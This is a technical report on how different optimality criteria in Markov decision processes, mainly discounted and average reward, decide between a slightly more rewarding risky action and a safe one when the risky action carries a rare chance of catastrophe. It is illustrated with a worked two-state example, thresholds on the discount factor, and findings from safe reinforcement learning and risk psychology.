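# Optimality criteria and safe choice in Markov decision processes with rare catastrophic states

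## Markov decision processes and a worked example

Some choices recur, and each time one option gives a slightly larger benefit but carries a tiny chance of disaster. A motorist who leaves the seat belt off saves a little effort on every trip, and a plant operator who skips an inspection saves an hour each week. On any single occasion, the disaster almost certainly does not happen. Whether the cautious option is still better depends on how the decision maker adds up gains and losses over time and across possible outcomes. Researchers in operations research, economics and artificial intelligence have proposed many rules for doing this, called optimality criteria, and two criteria can rank the same courses of action in opposite orders.

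The standard setting for comparing optimality criteria is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice from 1950s operations research. It is also the basic model of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### The model

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines a finite MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each state-action pair, and a table of transition probabilities. At each time step, the agent picks an action, collects the reward for that action in the current state, and moves at random to a next state. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, a restriction called the Markov property. The model can still account for history, because a modeller can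 include the relevant history in the state. For example, a machine that wears out can have one state for each level of wear.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is stationary if it does not change over time, and deterministic if it never chooses between actions at random. Under a stationary policy, the states form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Comparing stationary policies therefore means comparing their chains and the rewards collected along them.

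A state is transient if an agent that starts there has some chance of never returning. It is recurrent if return is certain, which in a finite chain means that the agent returns infinitely often. An absorbing state is a recurrent state that the agent never leaves once it enters. Recurrent states group into recurrent classes, which are sets of states that can all reach one another and from which no path leads out. These labels depend on the chain, and therefore on the policy, so the same state can be transient under one policy and recurrent under another.

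### The worked example

The example has two states, normal operation and catastrophe. In normal operation the agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in normal operation. The risky action gives a reward of 1 + b, where the bonus b is 0.1, and moves the agent to the catastrophe with probability ε, one in a million. In the catastrophe the agent has no choice of action and receives a reward of −9 at every step. Its loss per step relative to safe operation is D = 1 − (−9) = 10. The agent receives the bonus even on the step that triggers the catastrophe, and the rewards of −9 begin one step later.

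With a choice in only one state, there are two deterministic stationary policies, always safe and always risky. Under several criteria, it is enough to compare these two. Grand-Clément and Petrik, relying on Puterman's textbook on MDPs, note that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal under each of the three criteria they study: discounted reward, long-run average reward and Blackwell optimality (being optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1). Under other criteria, the best policy can be one that randomises or changes with time, for example by taking the risky action for a thousand steps and the safe action ever after.

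Three variants differ in what happens around the catastrophe.

In the first, the agent never leaves the catastrophic state. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, tie unsafe choices to this kind of irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to life. Which losses count as irrecoverable depends partly on whose problem the modeller is describing. Being wrecked ends a robot's run, but a firm that owns fifty robots faces only a delay and a bill.

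A recoverable catastrophe ends with probability q at each step, after which the agent returns to normal operation and chooses again. A visit lasts 1/q steps on average, with an average loss of D/q relative to safe operation. With q = 0.01, the average visit lasts 100 steps and the average loss is 1,000. The example does not fix q because the results depend heavily on its value.

The last variant adds a background hazard ε₀, the probability per step of catastrophe under the safe action. The risky action raises this probability to ε₀ + ε. The catastrophe can be permanent or recoverable, with or without the background hazard, so there are four cases.

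| Catastrophe | Chance per step of entering it: safe / risky action | Chance per step of leaving it | Chain under "always safe" | Chain under "always risky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0 / ε | 0 | Both states absorbing | Normal transient, catastrophe absorbing |
| Recoverable | 0 / ε | q | Normal absorbing, catastrophe transient | Both states recurrent |
| Permanent, with background hazard | ε₀ / ε₀ + ε | 0 | Normal transient, catastrophe absorbing | Normal transient, catastrophe absorbing |
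| Recoverable, with background hazard | ε₀ / ε₀ + ε | q | Both states recurrent | Both states recurrent |

Under "always safe", the chain in the top row has two recurrent classes, one for each state, so an agent stays forever in the state where it starts. An MDP is multichain if at least one deterministic stationary policy induces two or more recurrent classes, and unichain if every such policy induces exactly one (*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, 2021). The top row is therefore multichain, and the other three are unichain. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) explains that each policy in a unichain problem earns the same long-run average reward from every starting state, whereas a multichain problem may need a separate answer for each part of the state space. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) adds that a single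 run of a multichain MDP may not yield data from all the parts that matter. An agent in a permanent catastrophe, for example, learns nothing more about normal operation.

A very small change can turn an MDP from one type into another. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) gives a small example in which adding one self-loop, a transition from a state back to itself, turns a unichain MDP into a multichain one. In the worked example, lowering q from one in a billion to zero changes the type, as does lowering ε₀ from one in a billion to zero when the catastrophe is permanent. Nobody could detect either change from a few thousand steps of data. A reader can find the type of a two-state MDP by inspection, but Grand-Clément and Petrik note that checking whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard in general (no known method does it efficiently for large problems), even when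 every probability is known.

### Notation

Authors use the same letters for different things. *Optimal Nudging* uses ρ for the long-run average reward. Here that quantity is called the gain, and ρ is an interest rate. When describing earlier work, Grand-Clément and Petrik use ε for a lower bound on all transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, an "ε-greedy" policy acts at random some of the time. Engineers who minimise costs often use α for the discount factor. The meanings below apply throughout this report.

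| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| b | Bonus per step for the risky action | 0.1 |
| ε | Probability per step that the risky action adds to the chance of catastrophe | 0.000001 |
| D | Loss per step in the catastrophe, relative to safe operation | 10 |
| q | Probability per step of leaving a recoverable catastrophe | Open |
| ε₀ | Background hazard | 0 in the basic version |
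| γ | Discount factor: a reward t steps ahead counts γ to the power t | Open |
| ρ | Interest rate, (1 − γ)/γ; near 0 when γ is near 1 | Open |
| θ | Risk-aversion parameter: the larger it is, the more bad outcomes weigh | Open |
| α | Tail level: the worst fraction of cases over which conditional value at risk takes the mean | Open |

### How a small probability accumulates

Over a single step, the risky action's bonus of 0.1 is ten thousand times the expected first-step loss from catastrophe, εD = 0.00001. This comparison leaves out the loss of 10 at every further step after a catastrophe, and the fact that the agent will face the same choice again at later steps.

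The chance of getting through one risky step unharmed is 1 − ε. Given that the agent is still in normal operation, each step is a fresh draw, so the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − ε) to the power n, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − ε)^n, which for small ε is close to 1 − e^(−nε).

The table gives this probability for the basic example and for a version with a background hazard of one in ten million.

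| Steps | Always risky, ε₀ = 0 | Always safe, ε₀ = 0.0000001 | Always risky, ε₀ = 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 66.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 63.2% | 99.998% |

In the basic example, the first catastrophe occurs after a million steps on average, and the probability that it has occurred passes one half after about 693,000 steps. How remote this is depends on the length of a step. A million steps take about 2,700 years for an agent that acts once a day, but less than twelve days for one that acts once a second. The safe policy avoids the catastrophe forever if there is no background hazard, but adding one makes the catastrophe eventually certain under both policies, so the safe action only delays it.

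Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, applied the formula above to car trips. They estimated that a person's chance of a fatal accident on a single trip in the United States was about one in 3.5 million, and of a disabling injury about one in 100,000. An average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. Over that span the chances rise to about 0.01 for a fatal accident and 0.33 for at least one disabling injury. They noted that the formula assumes accidents happen at random and independently. Real drivers differ in skill and habits, so the figures describe only an average driver.

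They also explained why experience misleads drivers about seat belts. Each uneventful trip reinforces leaving the belt off, because wearing it takes effort and brings no visible benefit. Similarly, in the worked example, if a thousand agents each take the risky action a thousand times, about 999 of them see only bonuses.

To test whether a longer view changes minds, Slovic and his co-authors gave 79 volunteers, most of them students, either the single-trip probabilities or the lifetime ones. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear belts more, while about 10% of the single-trip group expected any change. Support for compulsory protection was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each group also read a statement that belts are unnecessary or that they are important, so the probabilities alone may not explain the difference.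 The volunteers also reported only their intentions, and Slovic and his co-authors did not check whether they later wore belts more.

Later psychological research supports the general point. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as showing that people underestimate cumulative risks on average, though the average may hide one group that underestimates them severely and another that slightly overestimates them. People can easily overestimate a cumulative risk by multiplying the risk of one exposure by the number of exposures. The materials for the paper's own experiment, on infection at a holiday dinner, put the risk at 40% for ten people and an infection rate of 4%. That is ten times 4%, but the formula for independent risks gives about 34%. In the worked example, multiplication is a good approximation at a thousand steps, where nε is 0.1%, but at a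 million steps it gives 100% when the actual chance is 63%.

According to *High impact low probability events*, a research review, people often neglect the risk of a rare disaster before one strikes, then overestimate it once vivid images circulate. For an agent in a permanent catastrophe, any such revision comes too late to help.

### Two routes to safe behaviour

Deciding which action is better still requires a rule for weighing a 63% chance of catastrophe in a million steps against 0.1 per step. One way to get the agent to act safely is to find a criterion under which the safe action is optimal with the existing rewards. Another is to keep the criterion and add a penalty for entering the catastrophic state, a constraint on the probability of entering it, or a filter that blocks dangerous actions before they take effect.

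Changing the criterion can reverse a choice. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce a small example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while another has an expected return of 310 + 2γ and never returns less than that. A risk-neutral chooser, who ranks policies by expected return alone, picks the first because its expected return is one unit higher, while a chooser who looks only at the worst outcome picks the second. The worst-outcome criterion can be too cautious. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested a learning rule based on it in a simulated cliff world and found the rule extremely pessimistic.

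García and Fernández's survey instead separates methods that modify the optimality criterion from methods that modify exploration, which means trying out actions during learning. It puts constraints in the first group. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) repeats this division, with constrained optimisation on one side and "shielding" methods, which replace risky actions, on the other. One shielding method, SAILR, switches to a backup policy when the estimated extra cost of an action exceeds a threshold. Constraints have since become a subject of their own, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) organise *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* around them.

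García and Fernández's distinction is sensible for choosing an algorithm. To explain why the safe action is right, though, it helps more to group constraints with penalties and filters, because in all three a designer has identified the catastrophe beforehand and told the agent to avoid it. SAILR needs a backup policy, which its users assume is safe with high probability. A criterion such as discounted reward needs no list of forbidden states. If it ranks the safe action highest, that is because of how it totals the rewards already in the model. But someone still has to choose γ, θ or α, just as someone has to choose the size of a penalty, and a value chosen only to rank the safe action highest justifies that action no better than a penalty would.

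## Discounted reward

Discounted reward is the most popular criterion in reinforcement learning. It ranks policies by the expected total of their discounted rewards, with a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1. If r_t is the reward at step t, the discounted value of a policy that starts in state s is

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Without discounting, the total reward over an endless run is usually infinite, and if two policies both have infinite totals, the totals don't show which policy is better. Discounting keeps the total finite. A reward of 1 at every step has the value 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon and is a rough measure of how many steps ahead matter. About 37% of the total weight lies beyond this horizon, but when γ is 0.99, only about 0.004% lies more than 1,000 steps away.

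### The Bellman equation

Finding the best policy does not require a list of every possible future. Under the best policy, the value of a state is the reward for the best current action plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

V*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ].

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the Bellman equation. A policy is optimal if, in every state, its action attains the maximum on the right-hand side when we substitute the policy's own value for V*. So to show that "always safe" is optimal, we only need to show that the agent cannot gain by taking the risky action once and the safe action ever after.

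A program can solve the equation by starting with any guess at the values, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* explains that each round multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most γ, so all guesses converge to the same answer. Convergence slows as γ approaches 1. In the worked example, the error in the value of a permanent catastrophe halves every 69 rounds at γ = 0.99 and about every 6,900 rounds at γ = 0.9999.

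### The threshold in the worked example

If the catastrophe is permanent and there is no background hazard, deriving the condition for the safe action to be optimal takes four steps.

1. "Always safe" earns 1 per step, so its value in normal operation is 1/(1 − γ).
2. The catastrophe pays 1 − D per step forever, so its value is (1 − D)/(1 − γ).
3. Starting a step in the catastrophe instead of in normal operation therefore costs D/(1 − γ).
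4. A single risky step gains b at once. With probability ε it puts the agent in the catastrophe at the next step, which counts γ times as much as the current one, so the expected cost is γεD/(1 − γ).

The safe action is better when the cost in step 4 exceeds b. Multiplying both sides by the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ gives

εD > bρ, or equivalently γ > b/(b + εD).

At exact equality the two actions are equally good. Comparing "always safe" directly with "always risky" leads to the same condition.

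If the agent could invest the bonus b at interest rate ρ, it would receive bρ at every later step. The risky step that earned the bonus also creates an expected loss of εD at every later step. The inequality means that the safe action is optimal exactly when the expected loss is larger than the interest.

With b = 0.1 and εD = 0.00001, the threshold discount factor is 0.1/0.10001, or about 0.99990001, so the effective horizon must exceed 10,001 steps. Over that many steps, the chance of a catastrophe under the risky policy is about 1%, which is also the ratio of the bonus to the loss per step.

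| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Safe action wins if ε is above | Best action at ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 900 | Risky |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 9,900 | Risky |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 in 99,900 | Risky |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1 in 999,900 | Risky, by a hair |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 1 in 9,999,900 | Safe |

A designer could instead keep γ at 0.99 and lower the reward for catastrophe, but D would have to rise from 10 to more than 1,010. Many training programs end the episode when something goes wrong and give no further reward. In the worked example, this would change the reward for catastrophe from −9 to 0, reducing D to 1 and raising the required horizon to more than 100,001 steps.

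The length of a step can also change which action is optimal. Suppose an engineer makes a controller act ten times as often, so that the bonus, the loss and the probability of catastrophe per step all fall to a tenth. If γ stays at 0.99995, the effective horizon is still 20,000 steps, but these now cover only a tenth of the time, and the optimal action changes from the safe one to the risky one. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, warns of sensitivity to both the length of a step and γ itself, noting that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%.

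The worked example has a single threshold because the expected loss from a risky step rises steadily with γ while the bonus stays fixed. In other problems, the optimal policy can switch back and forth as γ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one branch of a fork yields rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its discounted value, 50γ − 50γ², is highest at γ = 0.5 and zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The agent takes this branch for intermediate values of γ and the other branch for very small and very large ones. Even if a small increase in γ leaves the policy unchanged, a larger one may change it.

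### Adding a background hazard

With a background hazard ε₀, the safe action only delays the catastrophe. The cost of being in the catastrophe a step earlier than necessary falls from D/(1 − γ) to D/(1 − γ + γε₀), because an agent in normal operation now has less to lose. The safe action is optimal when

γεD > b(1 − γ + γε₀), or equivalently εD > b(ρ + ε₀).

The background hazard thus has the same effect as a higher interest rate. A background hazard of one in ten million raises the required horizon only from 10,001 to about 10,011 steps, while one in 20,000 raises it to about 20,001. Once the background hazard reaches one in 10,000, the risky action is optimal at every discount factor, however close to 1, because catastrophe is already likely enough under the safe action that the bonus is worth an extra one-in-a-million risk.

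If the catastrophe is recoverable, the recovery probability q is added to the same sum, and the condition becomes εD > b(ρ + ε₀ + q). With q = 0.01, the agent should take the risky action whatever the discount factor. The average loss per visit to the catastrophic state is 1,000, so a one-in-a-million chance of a visit adds only 0.001 to the expected loss.

### What a discount factor can stand for

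Whether an agent may reasonably look less than 10,001 steps ahead depends on why it discounts. In economics, γ usually describes time preference, a person's willingness to trade present for future benefits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Koopmans derived a constant discount factor in 1960 from stationarity (preferences depend on the delay between rewards, not the calendar date) and impatience (earlier rewards are better, other things equal). If γ = 0.99 reflects a person's actual time preference and that person alone bears the losses, taking the risky action is not a mistake. If the losses fall on other people, the agent's impatience gives them no reason to accept those losses. Market interest is a better reason to discount money, because the agent can invest the bonus and pay for later damage, but this works only for damage that money can repair.

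A discount factor γ can also represent the probability that the run continues after each step. Suppose the run stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, whatever the agent does, for example because someone switches a robot off. The chance of reaching step t is then γ^t, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted value. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) credits this observation to Derman (1970) and concludes that a discounted problem can be treated as a problem that ends after finitely many steps with probability 1.

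Reading 1 − γ as the chance that a run stops at each step can justify ignoring a distant catastrophe. If a run lasts 100 steps on average and nothing matters afterwards, a bonus of 0.1 per step outweighs a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 per step. This justification requires 1 − γ to match the actual chance of stopping, and that chance to be the same in every state and for every action. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* cautions that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the chance varies. The harm must also end with the run, unlike a chemical spill that remains after the robot that caused it is switched off.

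Uncertainty about the chance of stopping greatly changes how future rewards are discounted. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that choosing a single γ means assuming that the chance of stopping at each step is known and constant. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) treats the rate of stopping as unknown and represents beliefs about it with a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers. The resulting discount function is hyperbolic, so in the long run it falls much more slowly than γ^t.

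Suppose the agent in the worked example believes that the chance of stopping at each step is either one in 50 or one in a million, and that both are equally likely. The average chance is about 0.01, which corresponds to γ = 0.99. But the expected run length is about 500,000 steps, because a run with the one-in-a-million chance would last a million steps on average. The safe action is therefore clearly optimal, but a planner who set γ = 0.99 to match the average chance of stopping would choose the risky one.

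A third common reason to discount is that it makes learning easier. As the effective horizon grows, estimates of long-run value from sampled rewards become noisier and computation takes longer. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* calls discounting artificial when γ is part of the solution method rather than the problem. In its test of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, higher values of γ slowed convergence while lower ones produced worse policies. An engineer who sets γ to 0.99 for this reason has no grounds for ignoring the catastrophe, but the program finds the best policy for a different problem, in which events thousands of steps away hardly count.

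### What rationality requires of discounting

Perhaps the requirements of rational choice settle how much an agent should discount. Pitis studies this by setting out seven axioms for preferences over "prospects", each of which consists of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Four axioms come from standard expected utility theory: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity. Together they imply that an agent ranks uncertain prospects by the expected value of some utility function. Three more concern behaviour over time:

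- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies generate the same random process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the next step onwards in the same way just before and just after it takes the current action.
- Horizon continuity: following one policy for n steps and another afterwards approaches the utility of following the first one forever, as n grows.

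Pitis proves that such preferences lead to an equation much like Bellman's. The utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy is

R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected utility of what follows.

The function Γ replaces the discount factor and can vary with the state and action. It can exceed 1 for some states and actions, provided that the contribution of the future still vanishes in the long run.

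A fixed γ is therefore more restrictive than the axioms. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. The utilities are 50 for staying on the high path, 0 for the middle path and 100 for the low one, with further values for routes that jump down. No three-state MDP with a fixed γ can reproduce them. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards fit the utilities of the best routes, staying on the high path has a value of −30 and staying on the middle one has a value of −20, which reverses their order. A supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* gives discount values that do fit the utilities, including 0.5 for staying on the high path and 0.9 for staying on the low one.

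Because of this freedom, the axioms do not determine whether an agent should risk a rare catastrophe. Agents with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 both satisfy all seven axioms, yet the first takes the risky action and the second does not. An agent could also use 0.99 in normal operation and 0.99999 once it is in the catastrophe. A permanent catastrophe would then have a value of −900,000. The expected loss from one risky step would be about 0.89, far above the bonus, so the agent would act safely despite its short horizon in normal operation.

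Pitis also shows that, for any fixed γ, a designer can in principle rewrite the rewards without changing the optimal policy or its values. For example, if an agent's true discount factor is 0.99999 and its rewards are rewritten for γ = 0.99, the safe action pays 1,000 per step, the risky one about 1,000.09, and the catastrophe −9,000. The loss per step grows from 10 to 10,000 to make up for the shorter horizon. This is little help in practice, because computing the new rewards requires the optimal values, which the designer is trying to find. The rewritten problem may also rank the suboptimal policies wrongly, which matters if the agent never finds the optimal one.

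Horizon continuity forces some long-run discounting, but Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, instead prefer one policy to another if it is at least as good at every sufficiently distant finite horizon. Their discount factor must lie between 0 and 1, can vary with each observation and action, and may equal 1 throughout. In the worked example, an agent with a factor of 1 would choose "always safe" because that policy's expected total reward overtakes that of "always risky" after about 20,000 steps. In their theorem the discount factor follows from the preferences, so a designer who changes it for convenience also changes the goal.

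### Caution and gambling near ruin

In the worked example, the agent has no warning of the catastrophe because the danger is the same at every step in normal operation. In many real problems, however, an agent can see ruin approaching, as when a firm's cash runs low. In the preprint *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) studies this kind of problem with a risk-neutral agent that maximises discounted reward.

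The state is a whole number S, the agent's distance from an absorbing catastrophe at 0. A safe action changes S by a fixed amount. A risky action adds a win to S with probability p and otherwise subtracts a loss. The reward is the change in S, so a gain of 20 is worth twice a gain of 10. Chen solved the Bellman equation for 495 combinations of parameters, which fall into two main types. In growth, both actions raise S on average, and the risky one raises it more. In decline, both lower S on average, and the safe one lowers it less.

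| | Growth example | Decline example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action: win | +24, with probability 0.65 | +30, with probability 0.40 |
| Risky action: loss | −30, with probability 0.35 | −50, with probability 0.60 |
| Average change from the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Value of the catastrophe | −100 | −100,000 |
| Best action near the catastrophe | Safe, in the nearest 30 states | Risky, in the nearest 16 states |

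In the growth example, the agent takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, even though the risky action has a higher expected reward at each step, because a single loss of 30 from any of these states means ruin. It takes small safe steps until it can survive a loss, then starts taking the risky action. The potential loss of all future growth is enough to make the agent cautious, even without a risk-averse objective.

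In decline the agent does the opposite, and in all 69 cases it gambled in the states nearest ruin. From any of the 16 nearest states, the safe action leads straight into the catastrophe, while the gamble has a 40% chance of postponing it. Ruin comes eventually under every policy, so the agent can only delay it. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a catastrophe worth −100,000 points, a delay of one step is worth 5,000 points, far more than the gamble's extra average loss of 2 points. The background hazard in the worked example has a similar effect, because an agent that is likely to meet disaster anyway has less reason to avoid risk.

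Biologists have described a related pattern in foraging animals. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts experiments by Caraco and colleagues, who offered yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, a choice between a steady food supply and a variable one with the same average. The birds preferred the steady supply when they had ample energy and the variable one when they were short of it. Later work by Lim and colleagues suggests that animals become indifferent to risk when their energy reserves are very low or very high. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* describes the overall evidence for this pattern as mixed.

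Chen compares the agent's behaviour with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In that theory, losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as equal gains. Chen's counterpart is the "loss sensitivity" of a state, the fall in value after a loss divided by the rise in value after a win:

λ*(S) = |V*(S) − V*(S − loss)| / |V*(S + win) − V*(S)|.

In growth, this ratio peaks near the edge of the safe zone and then settles at a constant. If r is the size of the loss divided by the size of the win, the constant is

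(z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z), where z lies between 0 and 1 and solves γ[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1.

This gives about 2.23 for the growth example. Unequal payoffs explain little of that, since the figure is still 2.14 when wins and losses are equal. The formula closely matched the computed values in all 343 growth cases, with a median error of 0.14%.

The ratio's match with the human figure of 2.25 depends on the parameters. With equal payoffs, the ratio rises from 1.55 to 4.34 as the chance of winning rises from 0.55 to 0.80. A high ratio also does not imply caution. Far from the boundary, where the ratio is 2.23, the agent always takes the risky action because both differences that make up the ratio are close to zero. Chen also found that changing the value of the catastrophe did not affect the constant, so the constant does not measure how bad ruin is. Chen does not claim that the model explains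 human behaviour.

To check that an agent could learn this behaviour, Chen ran Q-learning without giving the program the transition probabilities. It trained for 500,000 episodes, starting each in a random state and acting at random half the time. The learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline, and the safe and gambling zones both appeared. This learner could restart after each catastrophe, which an agent facing a permanent catastrophe outside a simulator cannot do. Chen also added random noise to the transitions, with a spread of up to half the size of a loss. The zones remained, and the constant changed by at most 9.6%.

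The model has one dimension, two actions and a single boundary, and Chen leaves richer settings to later work. A more important limitation for rare catastrophes is that losses in the model are common. In the growth example, a gamble within 30 states of the boundary has a 0.35 probability of causing ruin at the next step, so even an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, or an effective horizon of 20 steps, avoids it. In the worked example, an agent with the same discount factor would take the risky action whenever the chance of catastrophe was below one in 1,900 per step.

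## Average reward

With discounting, the agent in the worked example acts safely only if its effective horizon exceeds 10,001 steps, and somebody has to choose that horizon. The average-reward criterion removes the choice by giving every step the same weight. It ranks policies by their gain, the average reward per step over an endless run. For a policy that starts in state s, the gain is

g(s) = the limit, as N grows without bound, of (1/N) × the expected value of r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(N−1).

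*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* traces gain to Howard, who studied it in 1960 because the total undiscounted reward can be infinite. In a finite MDP, every stationary policy has a finite gain from every state.

Gain measures only the long-run reward per step. Rewards that the agent collects only for a limited time don't affect it, because the total is divided by the number of steps, N, and N grows without bound. A single bonus of one million at the first step adds 1,000 to the average over a thousand steps, 1 over a million steps, and nothing in the limit.

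### The link with discounted reward

Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, because the weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. At γ = 0.99, the first step has a weight of 1% and the hundredth a weight of 0.37%. As γ approaches 1 the weights even out, and the weighted average approaches the plain one. Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, show the connection with a series that goes back to Blackwell:

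(1 − γ)V(s) = g(s) + (1 − γ)h(s) + smaller terms.

Here h is the bias, the subject of the next section. Every term after the first vanishes as γ approaches 1, so the gain is the limit of (1 − γ)V. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits this result to Puterman's textbook and states it for a fixed policy and fixed transition probabilities, two conditions that matter below.

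In the worked example, "always safe" has (1 − γ)V = 1 at every discount factor. If the catastrophe is permanent, "always risky" has

(1 − γ)V = [ρ(1 + b) + ε(1 − D)] / (ρ + ε).

This is an average of 1.1, weighted by the interest rate ρ, and −9, weighted by ε. At γ = 0.99, ρ is about 10,000 times as large as ε and the average is 1.099. At γ = 0.999999, the weights are almost equal and the average is −3.95. As ρ shrinks towards zero, the average approaches −9.

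### The three variants

| Variant | Gain of "always safe" | Gain of "always risky" | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent catastrophe | 1 | −9 | Safe |
| Recoverable, average visit of 100 steps | 1 | 1.099 | Risky |
| Recoverable, average visit of 20,000 steps | 1 | 0.902 | Safe |
| Permanent, with background hazard | −9 | −9 | Neither |

When the catastrophe is permanent, an agent that always takes the risky action eventually enters it and receives −9 at every step thereafter. The bonuses collected beforehand don't affect the long-run average, so the gain is −9 for every positive ε, whatever the size of b. The expected average reward approaches this value slowly. Under "always risky", it is 1.05 over the first 10,000 steps, 0.61 over the first 100,000 and −2.62 over the first million. It comes within 0.1 of the gain only after about 100 million steps.

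Taking the risky action for a limited time also lowers the gain. An agent that takes the risky action for 1,000 steps and the safe one from then on has a 99.9% chance of averaging 1 in the long run and a 0.1% chance of averaging −9, which gives a gain of 0.99. Any agent that avoids the catastrophe forever must have taken the risky action only finitely many times, so its bonuses do not affect the long-run average. The gain of every policy in this variant is therefore 1 minus 10 times the probability of ever entering the catastrophe, so maximising gain is equivalent to minimising that probability.

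A recoverable catastrophe leads to an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under "always risky", the agent alternates between normal operation, for a million steps on average, and the catastrophe, for 1/q steps on average. Each spell of normal operation yields bonuses worth b/ε = 100,000, and each catastrophe costs D/q. The safe action is better when the cost is larger, that is, when

εD/q > b.

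The left-hand side is the expected loss from a single risky step. In the example, the safe action is better only if the catastrophe lasts more than 10,000 steps on average, which is nearly fourteen months if a step is an hour. For shorter catastrophes, the agent should keep taking the bonus and accept the occasional disaster.

With a background hazard, a permanent catastrophe becomes certain under both policies, so both gains are −9. At a background hazard of one in ten million, "always safe" keeps the agent in normal operation for ten million steps on average, compared with about 909,000 for "always risky", but this difference does not affect an average over an endless run. A third action that earned nothing and caused the catastrophe half the time would also have a gain of −9. Comparing the policies' biases can break such ties. If the catastrophe is recoverable, the background hazard does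 not cause a tie, and the safe action is better when εD > b(q + ε₀).

### The jump at zero

The gain of "always risky" is −9 whether ε is one in a million or one in a thousand trillion. When ε is zero, the gain is 1.1 and the risky action is better. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives a similar example in which the rare transition raises the gain. A state with reward 0 leads, with probability ε per step, to an absorbing state with reward 1. The gain from the first state is 1 for every positive ε and 0 at ε = 0.

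The weighted average above explains the jump, because the weights depend on the ratio of ε to ρ. For any fixed positive ε, ρ becomes much smaller than ε as γ approaches 1, so in the limit the catastrophe receives all the weight. If ε is zero, the catastrophe has no weight at any γ. There is no jump at a fixed discount factor. For example, with γ = 0.99, raising ε from zero to one in a thousand trillion lowers (1 − γ)V by about one trillionth.

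Avrachenkov and colleagues treat this behaviour as a singular perturbation, in which an arbitrarily small change in a linear program's coefficients makes its solutions jump. A linear program maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, and can solve both discounted and average-reward MDPs. Avrachenkov and colleagues proved Altman's 2006 conjecture that the average-reward program is the limit of the discounted one under such a perturbation, with 1 − γ as the small change.

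Because of the jump, a tiny error in ε can change which action maximizes gain. If each step takes one second and ε is one in a thousand trillion, the first catastrophe would come after about 32 million years on average. A planner who uses this value of ε chooses the safe action, while one who rounds it to zero chooses the risky one. No realistic amount of data could show which planner is right, a problem discussed in a later section.

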